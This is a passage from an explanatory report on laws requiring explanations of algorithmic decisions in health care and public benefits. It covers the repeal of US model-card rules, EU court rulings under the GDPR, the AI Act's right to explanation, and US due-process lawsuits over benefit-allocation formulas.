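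From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, its known risks, the data it learned from, its performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the information had to be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link. The result, often called a model card, documents the system but does not explain individual outputs.

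ONC has repealed these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed a rule, HTI-5, to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model cards (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It still removes the model cards. It also ends the requirement that developers show they manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The old requirements remain formally in force until the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

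#### Arguments over the repeal

ONC's main argument was that the model cards didn't seem to help. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that they had improved patient care, for example by leading to the removal of deficient algorithms. This argument is weak because the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it. ONC also said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule covered the safety of algorithms.

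HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule and includes savings into the indefinite future, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and expected a number of the changes to benefit developers and healthcare providers, but its statement did not specifically mention the model cards.

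Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the repeal opposed it. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right, because a committee choosing a sepsis model has time to compare training data and error rates, while a doctor on a night shift doesn't. It also weakens ONC's point that clinicians rarely opened the cards. But the repeal's opponents would have a stronger case if they could show that hospitals had used the cards to reject or fix bad tools.

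Nonalgorithmic also warns that, for the many decision-support tools outside FDA's device review, the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. That slightly overstates the gap. A developer that relies on section 520(o)(1)(E) still has to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and FDA's list overlaps with ONC's on purpose, data and validation. However, the developer can decide without first asking FDA that its tool qualifies, and FDA's list omits who paid for the tool and how the developer will monitor it after a hospital starts using it.

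Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for an update whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. If a patient is later harmed, the clinic may have no record of what the vendor had promised.

### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not require anyone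 to explain an output to a clinician or patient.

The rule was still in force in November 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, but HTI-5 will make it harder to follow. ONC's source attributes included whether a tool used specific demographic data, as the HIMSS fact sheet shows, so a hospital could look up much of what it needed to know. From 28 December, it may have to ask each vendor instead. ONC justified the repeal partly by pointing to this rule, even though hospitals need the kind of information ONC was removing to follow it.

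### AI that FDA regulates as a device

For AI that does count as a device, FDA also focuses on documentation of the system. In 2024 it published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators, recommending that developers communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations, and includes a sample model card. Neither document is binding, and neither makes an explanation of each output a general condition for selling a device.

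The public can see less information about an AI device than FDA's reviewers can. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The developer usually publishes a summary that describes the device and its intended use, compares it with the older product, and outlines the tests that support the claim. The regulation that sets out what these summaries contain applies to every kind of device and has no separate heading for an AI model's training data. A hospital that wants to know whether a cleared model was trained on data from patients like its own may therefore have to ask the manufacturer.

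## What explanation does European law give patients and claimants?

US rules on AI suggestions mostly concern what developers should tell clinicians and hospitals. European Union law also gives rights to patients and benefits claimants. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data in every field. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but most of those rules do not apply yet.

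Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Fully automated decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. An insurer therefore can't rely on contractual necessity alone to have software reject claims on the basis of diagnoses.

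Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Lawyers long disagreed about how much explanation this required, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, some scholars saw a full right to explanation and others only a limited right to be informed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the question in 2025, but its ruling covers only decisions that count as solely automated.

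### When a score counts as the decision

The leading case on what counts as an automated decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

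The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

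A European insurer that hired a company like naviHealth could raise the same problem. Suppose the company predicts a stay of 16.6 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the insurer almost always follows these predictions, the prediction probably counts as the decision, and the company must explain it. The company could not avoid this duty by calling its tool a guide, since the court rejected much the same argument from SCHUFA. If the insurer's reviewers read the medical notes and often approve more days, the prediction is only one piece of evidence and Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

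One patient's file can't show which of these is happening. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 predictions and stopped paying within a day of the predicted date in 960 cases. That could mean either that the reviewers relied blindly on the predictions or that the predictions were good. The cases in which the patient's own doctor asked for a longer stay would be more revealing. If there were 200 of them and the reviewers followed the prediction in 190, it would be hard to maintain that they were deciding for themselves, although the CJEU didn't set a percentage.

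The test is harder to meet for most clinical suggestions. A radiologist who examines a scan and reaches the same diagnosis as the software has not necessarily relied on it. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's plain diagnoses rejected roughly seven in ten of its wrong ones, so its output did not determine their diagnoses. A triage score that sends patients to the back of the queue before anyone examines them would be much more likely to meet the test.

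Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a paradox in which the human clinician, who usually remains the formal decision-maker, is supposed to protect patients but may also deprive them of their claim to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling makes this paradox less severe. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the ruling means that human involvement made no difference where people followed the score in almost every case. The same should be true of a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends.

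However, in SCHUFA a separate company produced the score. If a hospital runs its own tool and its own doctor makes the decision, the hospital has the information, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. A court might then ask only whether the doctor really made the decision.

### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

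Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information. The agency challenged the order, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce that judgment, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

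- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value;
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much. The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the agency used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the agency used the data.

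Sending CK the formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The right exists so that people can give their view and contest the decision, and most people can't do that from an equation. The CJEU also held that an organisation can't avoid explaining its decision because the calculation is complex. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it gave her, it has to explain the difference.

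The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. The Swiss banking and financial law site cdbf.ch describes this as a good method and links it to the work of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. The judgment leaves the choice to the national court, so counterfactual explanations aren't compulsory.

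The judgment does less to help CK check whether an explanation is true. She can check her personal data for errors under the general right of access. The Vienna court had also wanted her to be able to test whether the decision rested on the information she received, and warned that companies could otherwise give false explanations. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores or any similar test she could carry out herself.

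### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the details. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires case-by-case balancing.

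*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls this a first step, since consumers still have no right to get the protected information directly. Disclosure to an authority may still help a patient, because an authority with technical staff could run the model and compare its behaviour with the explanation she received. She would learn little from the model weights herself.

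The procedure is unlikely to be quick. More than five years passed between the 2019 judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna. A process that slow would not help someone in Frances Walter's position, who needs to know within days why an insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home.

### Could a post-hoc explanation describe what was "actually applied"?

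The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. CK received a plausible explanation that the factors were weighted equally, but this apparently did not describe the real assessment, and the CJEU did not accept it. The CJEU did not discuss neural networks or post-hoc methods, so national courts will have to decide how the judgment applies to them.

A feature attribution on its own looks risky. With the earlier invented denial score, age gets a Shapley value of zero if the insurer compares an 85-year-old woman with other people over 80. She would wrongly conclude that the insurer had not used her age, and the explanation would fail the CJEU's most basic requirement.

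Counterfactual explanations are safer because they are easier to check, but one that mentioned only her length of stay would still hide that the insurer used her age. The insurer would therefore do best to list all the data it used and then give the counterfactuals. This is easy for the denial score, which has two inputs, but with 200 inputs someone would have to decide which changes to mention, and the judgment gives no rule for that choice.

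A post-hoc explanation does not seem to breach the law merely because it is simplified. The CJEU quotes official guidelines that ask for "simple ways" to convey the rationale and do not require disclosure of the full algorithm, and every simple account leaves something out. But this does not excuse an account that is wrong about the person it concerns. An approximation would probably be acceptable if the insurer had checked it against the real model for that person's case, and hard to defend if the insurer had only assumed it was accurate.

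The same applies when a language model writes the reasons. A justification it writes months later would not be enough, so the insurer would need to have kept the original inputs and the same version of the model to test which facts mattered.

An interpretable model would avoid most of these difficulties, since the insurer could put the model's few rules into plain language. For scans, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help, because the relevant personal data is the image, and no patient can contest a diagnosis by learning which pixels would have changed it.

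### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. One consists of AI that is part of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and needs an outside body's approval under the product laws in Annex I. Most diagnostic software that reads scans belongs here, because it is a medical device. The other group consists of uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Both groups are subject to Articles 13, 14 and 26:

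- **Article 13** requires providers, meaning the companies that develop or market the system, to make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.
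- **Article 26** is about deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, they must tell those people.

Like the American approach, Articles 13 and 14 mostly require system documentation for professionals. Neither plainly requires a model explanation for every output, and neither includes a test of faithfulness.

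Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision, so nobody has to prove that the human nearly always follows the system. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

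Article 86 requires something closer to a statement of reasons than to an explanation of the model's output. In a case like Walter's, the insurer would have to disclose the prediction of 16.6 days, what its medical director did with it, and which other facts led to the denial. But the insurer might satisfy Article 86 without explaining why the model predicted 16.6 days rather than 30.

#### Which health systems Article 86 covers

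The wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* limits the right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those under point 2 (critical infrastructure). Annex III does not list medical devices as such. The table shows how this affects health care and the dates from which Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply.

| System | Group | Right under Article 86? | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
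|---|---|---|---|
| Decides who is eligible for public benefits or health services | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Triages emergency patients | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Reads scans, as a medical device that needs outside approval | Annex I | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Helps a private insurer decide individual claims | Possibly neither | Doubtful | Unclear |

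The last row matters for people like Walter. Annex III covers benefit decisions made by or for public authorities, which could include a public health insurance fund. In private health insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing, which most naturally means deciding whom to insure and how much to charge. A tool that predicts when a customer's nursing-home care should end might fall outside both. If so, a privately insured patient would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the insurer drew strongly on the prediction.

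Ankolekar overlooks Article 86's limit to Annex III systems when she argues that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI recommendations. In her opening example, a radiologist's software finds a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being cancer. Software of this kind would normally be in the Annex I group, so Article 86 would not apply. The patient could still get her medical records and ask the radiologist for reasons under national medical law. If the software injured her, she could also seek evidence under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

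### When the AI Act's rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) confirms that the later date covers medical devices. The European Commission can also limit AI Act requirements that duplicate existing product law, so some duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect.

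Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 because legislators did not expressly postpone it. The amendment delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. The updated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the general starting date was still in place after the amendment.

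Even so, it is hard to find a system to which the right applies today. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay the right.

A transitional rule in the amending regulation is harder to get around. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exception for prohibited practices doesn't help a claimant who wants an explanation. Any Annex III system in use in December 2026 predates December 2027, so on a plain reading, its users can't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

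Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) advises that Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 will face the high-risk requirements only after a substantial modification. A private insurer could therefore use an old pricing model for years without meeting those requirements, as long as nobody substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age, so people who claim public benefits will eventually be better protected than customers of a private insurer with an old model.

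### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR rights already apply, but they may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. They would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a Council draft that emerged by March dropped them, which EDRi welcomed. Barczentewicz objects in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council's version of the whole reform cuts back the changes to the law itself, expands the preamble and gives regulators more power over interpretation.

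The Council's presidency circulated another compromise text on 21 May 2026, and talks continued in June. Unlike the AI Act amendments, the text was still only a proposal, so SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet remained the rulings to follow. If the final text keeps the present Article 22, both rulings should still largely apply.

### What would a useful explanation be for a patient?

Ankolekar argues more broadly that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. She does not discuss Dun & Bradstreet, which fills in some of the GDPR's requirements. But the CJEU designed its answer in that case to help CK contest a refusal. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy has nothing to contest yet, and needs to know how likely she is to have cancer, how often the software is wrong for people like her, and what happens if she waits.

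Article 86 is no more specific. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That aim is sensible for a denied benefit, but again it gives a doctor no guidance on how to discuss a suspicious scan. Austria's social affairs ministry has already commissioned *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide by Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for businesses answering Article 86 requests.

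More technical detail probably wouldn't help patients. Ankolekar notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, and that even highly educated people struggle with medical probabilities. She proposes telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Most of this is system documentation in plain language, and a hospital could provide it without knowing why the software gave a particular nodule a score of 87%.

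She would judge an explanation by whether patients can answer these questions after the appointment. This is better than checking whether they were given a leaflet, but it measures only understanding. CK could have fully understood "equal weighting" without knowing why the phone company turned her down.

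## What have courts done when a public body could not explain an algorithm's decision?

A public agency that cuts someone's home care can lose in court even if the cut was correct, because the person challenging it may only need to show that they never had a fair chance to contest the decision. A patient who sues a doctor, by contrast, has to prove that poor care caused harm, and a missing explanation doesn't prove that by itself.

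In the US, this rule comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as property for people who qualify for them. A state that wants to reduce them must therefore give notice and a fair hearing. Judges decide how much more the state must do using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh how much the benefit matters to the person, how likely the current procedure is to produce mistakes and how much a better one would reduce them, and what the better procedure would cost the government. The amendment doesn't generally bind private insurers.

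In Europe, the duty to give reasons has a similar effect. EU law imposes this duty on EU institutions, and national laws impose it on national bodies. Italy, for example, has had a general law requiring reasons for administrative decisions since 1990.

### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, which states run with federal money. In Idaho it paid for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state told some of them it was cutting their yearly budgets. In the lawsuit that followed, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the *Class Action Complaint* (posted by the ACLU of Idaho in 2019) alleged that the state made cuts of as much as 42% and used a calculation method that the state itself called secret.

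The model was simple and interpretable. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and software converted the answers into a dollar amount. For one woman, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments. The notice came with a copy of the calculation.

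People wanted to know why their budgets had fallen, and explaining that required both years' figures and a reason for the difference. The state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget didn't in itself deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The appeal court disagreed and found the notice inadequate because it did not specify why budgets had decreased.

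The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho then ruled on the whole system in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). It found that the tool was too unreliable and, separately, that people couldn't effectively challenge its results.

There was strong evidence that Idaho's tool was unreliable. The state had started with 3,512 records and thrown out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million, or identity numbers that matched nobody. The software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. Idaho's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The state knew it should update the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were too low. When staff still reviewed disputed budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. That figure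 probably overstates the general error rate, since people with bad budgets were the most likely to ask for a review, but it suggests that many complaints were justified.

The judge found several obstacles to a challenge:

- A participant could get a higher budget only if "health and safety" required it, but no rule defined the phrase. If the state refused, it didn't say why.
- Part of the score came from a 20-page assessment booklet, in which a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state wouldn't allow the booklet into hearings because a publisher held the copyright.
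- The state's newest draft notice let an assessor tick a box to say that she had "verified" an improvement, without saying how.
- Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and nobody was paid specifically to help them appeal.

The judge gave the state 90 days to produce plans instead of simply banning the tool. The plans had to cover how the state would improve and regularly test the tool, define "health and safety", let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet, and find each of them a competent helper. To address the publisher's worries, he suggested a confidentiality order and releasing only the scoring pages needed. In a partial settlement, the state also agreed to let participants and the public inspect its budget methods.

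### West Virginia's secret formula

*Michael T. v. Bowling* is the clearest case about secrecy, because the judge made no finding that the formula was inaccurate. West Virginia ran a similar Medicaid programme with about 4,500 places. A contractor, APS Healthcare, set each person's budget with a formula that it treated as its own property. The letters notifying people of their budgets gave an amount and no reasons. The state official in charge of home-care services testified that she didn't know specifically which factors went into the formula or how it weighted them.

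This mattered less while APS routinely approved requests for more money. In September 2014 the state discovered that the programme was overspending and took over those decisions. The number of people with approved funding above their budgets fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015. Several of the plaintiffs had lost much of their funding although their needs had not diminished.

In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of September 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia held that the plaintiffs would probably win. Due process requires a state to decide benefits by "ascertainable standards", meaning rules that people can find out and apply, and nobody in court could say what the budget formula's rules were. West Virginia replied that people could appeal, but the state had won every appeal hearing in the 2015–16 financial year, and at one its lawyer had argued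 that the hearing board couldn't examine the basis for the budget figure. The judge stressed that he was not ruling on whether the amounts themselves were lawful. He restored the plaintiffs' 2014 budgets until the case was decided.

The judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone subject to the formula, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. A year later, he declined to extend the restored budgets to all of them, at least for the time being (*T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia).

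#### How the state got its powers back

West Virginia then replaced the formula. A consulting firm analysed the programme's 2016 spending on people and identified, from hundreds of factors, the five that best explained why spending differed between them. The state turned these into tables that it planned to publish. A person's living situation sets a base range, and certain behaviours and limits on motor or personal-care skills add fixed amounts.

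In *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia describes how the state illustrated this for someone who lives with family, has extremely serious behaviour problems of one type and has the fourth level of motor skills. The correct sum is:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Base range for a family home | $38,283 | $44,231 |
| Behaviour | $4,287 | $4,287 |
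| Motor skills | $5,836 | $5,836 |
| Budget | $48,406 | $54,354 |

The state's filing gave a range of $47,087 to $53,035. The judge noticed that the state had used the wrong line of the table for behaviour, which made the budget $1,319 too low. He could never have caught such a mistake in the old formula.

Under the new system, people could check the answers that determined their budget, and a letter would explain the result and any change from the year before. A panel of at least three people, one with medical training, would consider requests for a larger budget. The judge allowed the old injunction to expire.

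He was probably right that the new rules were ascertainable, although the plaintiffs objected that nobody could tell where "moderately serious" behaviour ended and "very serious" behaviour began. But the tables were built from past spending, so even clear rules could reproduce past underfunding. Publishing a rule lets people argue about that, but it also makes the cuts easier to defend.

### Three Arkansas lawsuits

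For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. It used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, ranging from six to 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not change a tier they thought was wrong. By May, 47% of beneficiaries had lost hours and 43% had gained some.

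In the first lawsuit, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs challenged both the standards and the notices in federal court. After a three-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas (2016) rejected her claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards but agreed that the notices were inadequate. The judgment is listed as *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) describes the ruling as a relief for more than 7,000 people.

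The judge gave his reasons aloud in court, so the short written judgment doesn't explain why Arkansas won the argument that West Virginia lost. Arkansas probably won because it had defined tiers with hours assigned to each, while West Virginia couldn't list the factors in its formula. If so, a state can have lawful rules and still break the law by not telling people how the rules applied to them.

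The second lawsuit is more famous but has much less bearing on explanations. Seven people with severe disabilities sued in state court after losing 43% of their care hours on average. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Another plaintiff, Louella Jones, testified that she had gone without food and been left in soiled clothing. But the plaintiffs argued that Arkansas had adopted the algorithm improperly. State law requires public notice of a new rule, and the official notice mentioned a renamed programme and a pay rate but not the algorithm. A letter told beneficiaries that they would "continue to receive the same services".

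In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Chief Justice Kemp (2017) upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because they would probably succeed in arguing that the agency had given inadequate notice of its rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* reports that a lower court confirmed in May 2018 that the notice was inadequate. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) recounts that the agency then adopted a new rule and the lower court lifted its ban on the old one. In principle, an agency that loses such a case can give proper notice of the same algorithm and use it again without explaining any individual's result.

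Arkansas couldn't go back to letting nurses decide the hours of care either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve professional discretion because it was too subjective. The objection has some merit, since nurses may also construct their reasons after deciding. But a nurse could at least see that someone who can't feed himself needs more than the standard number of hours.

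The third lawsuit concerned a different assessment tool, which Arkansas introduced in 2019. Two of the plaintiffs lost some of their care hours and one, Ginger Elder, lost all of them. They appealed in time, which should have kept their care going until a hearing, but each went two or three months without it. The state said this was a mistake. Jacquelyn Dearmore also complained that her notice didn't give adequate reasons.

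Arkansas officials argued that they couldn't be sued personally because the right to a more detailed notice was not clearly established. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, Chief Judge Smith (2022) rejected this argument, citing *Jacobs*, *K.W.* and similar rulings from Alaska, North Carolina and Illinois. The federal appeal court was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no finding about the new tool. The ruling is still important for officials because, if the allegations are proved, they could have to pay damages themselves and can't claim that the law was too new for them to know about.

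The table separates the grounds of these rulings, which commentators often lump together as defeats for algorithms.

| Ruling | Missing explanation | Unreliable tool | Faulty rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| West Virginia, 2016 | Yes, provisionally | No finding | No |
| Arkansas, *Jacobs*, 2016 | Yes, in the notices | No finding | No |
| Arkansas, *Ledgerwood*, 2017 | No | No finding | Yes, provisionally |
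| Arkansas, *Elder*, 2022 | Yes, if the allegations are true | No finding | No |

### Florida's termination letters

The most recent major ruling on benefit notices, *Chianne D. v. Harris* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, 2026), did not involve AI. Florida had ended many people's Medicaid because their incomes were supposedly too high, without telling them what income it had counted or what the limit was. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers on the winning side, quotes the judge's view that the notices "border on the incomprehensible".

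The Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026) recounts Florida's argument that the law did not require individual facts in the notices, because people are presumed to know the law and could ask a call centre for more information. But the call centre blocked 54% of calls, and staff gave wrong answers to some callers who got through. The judge held that the state couldn't make people find the reasons for themselves. One mother learned only after hiring a lawyer that the state might have miscounted her household. Household size determines the income limit, so a letter stating the size the state had used could have exposed such a mistake immediately.

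The court ordered Florida to state in its notices the household size, the income it counted, the eligibility category and any change to that category, and the income limit. Until Florida fixes the notices, it can't end this group's coverage on the ground that their income is too high. Florida appealed in February 2026.

These are simple facts, and an agency that uses AI would have to provide their equivalents. If a model estimated the household's income, for example, the family would need to see the estimate and be able to correct it. An explanation of how the model works internally would be far less useful to them.

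### Teachers' scores and a prison sentence

Two cases from other fields show how far US courts have gone in each direction. In Houston, a school district used software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The software's owner kept the code and method secret, so the teachers couldn't reproduce their scores. Correcting one teacher's score would also have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's.

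In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers' due process claim over secret performance scores could go to trial, but he dismissed their other main constitutional claims. He did not order the company that produced the scores to reveal its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer can't use a secret score fairly in employment decisions, the remedy is to stop using it for those decisions. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't check.

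*State v. Loomis* (2016) had the opposite outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, rated him as high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating among his reasons for sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. The company would not disclose how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It pointed out that he could see his scores and check the inputs, which came from his own answers and his criminal record. The sentencing judge also had other reasons and said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court said judges can't use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to carry warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population,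 and that studies had questioned whether it overrated the risk from minority offenders.

The cases differ mainly in how much depended on the secret score. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of a score that no one at the district could check. In Wisconsin, a judge had to make his own decision and give his reasons. West Virginia's formula was closer to Houston's, because a person whose needs hadn't changed had almost no chance of avoiding the figure it produced.

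*Loomis* is the less convincing decision. Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction recorded in error, but not whether the algorithm gave too much weight to a correct one. The court also relied on judges to know how far a score had influenced them, and to resist it after reading a warning. The clinical trials give little reason to expect this, since doctors often followed wrong suggestions even when the explanation contained signs of a problem. An agency that wants to rely on *Loomis* would do better to show how often its staff depart from the score than to attach warnings to it.

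### European rulings

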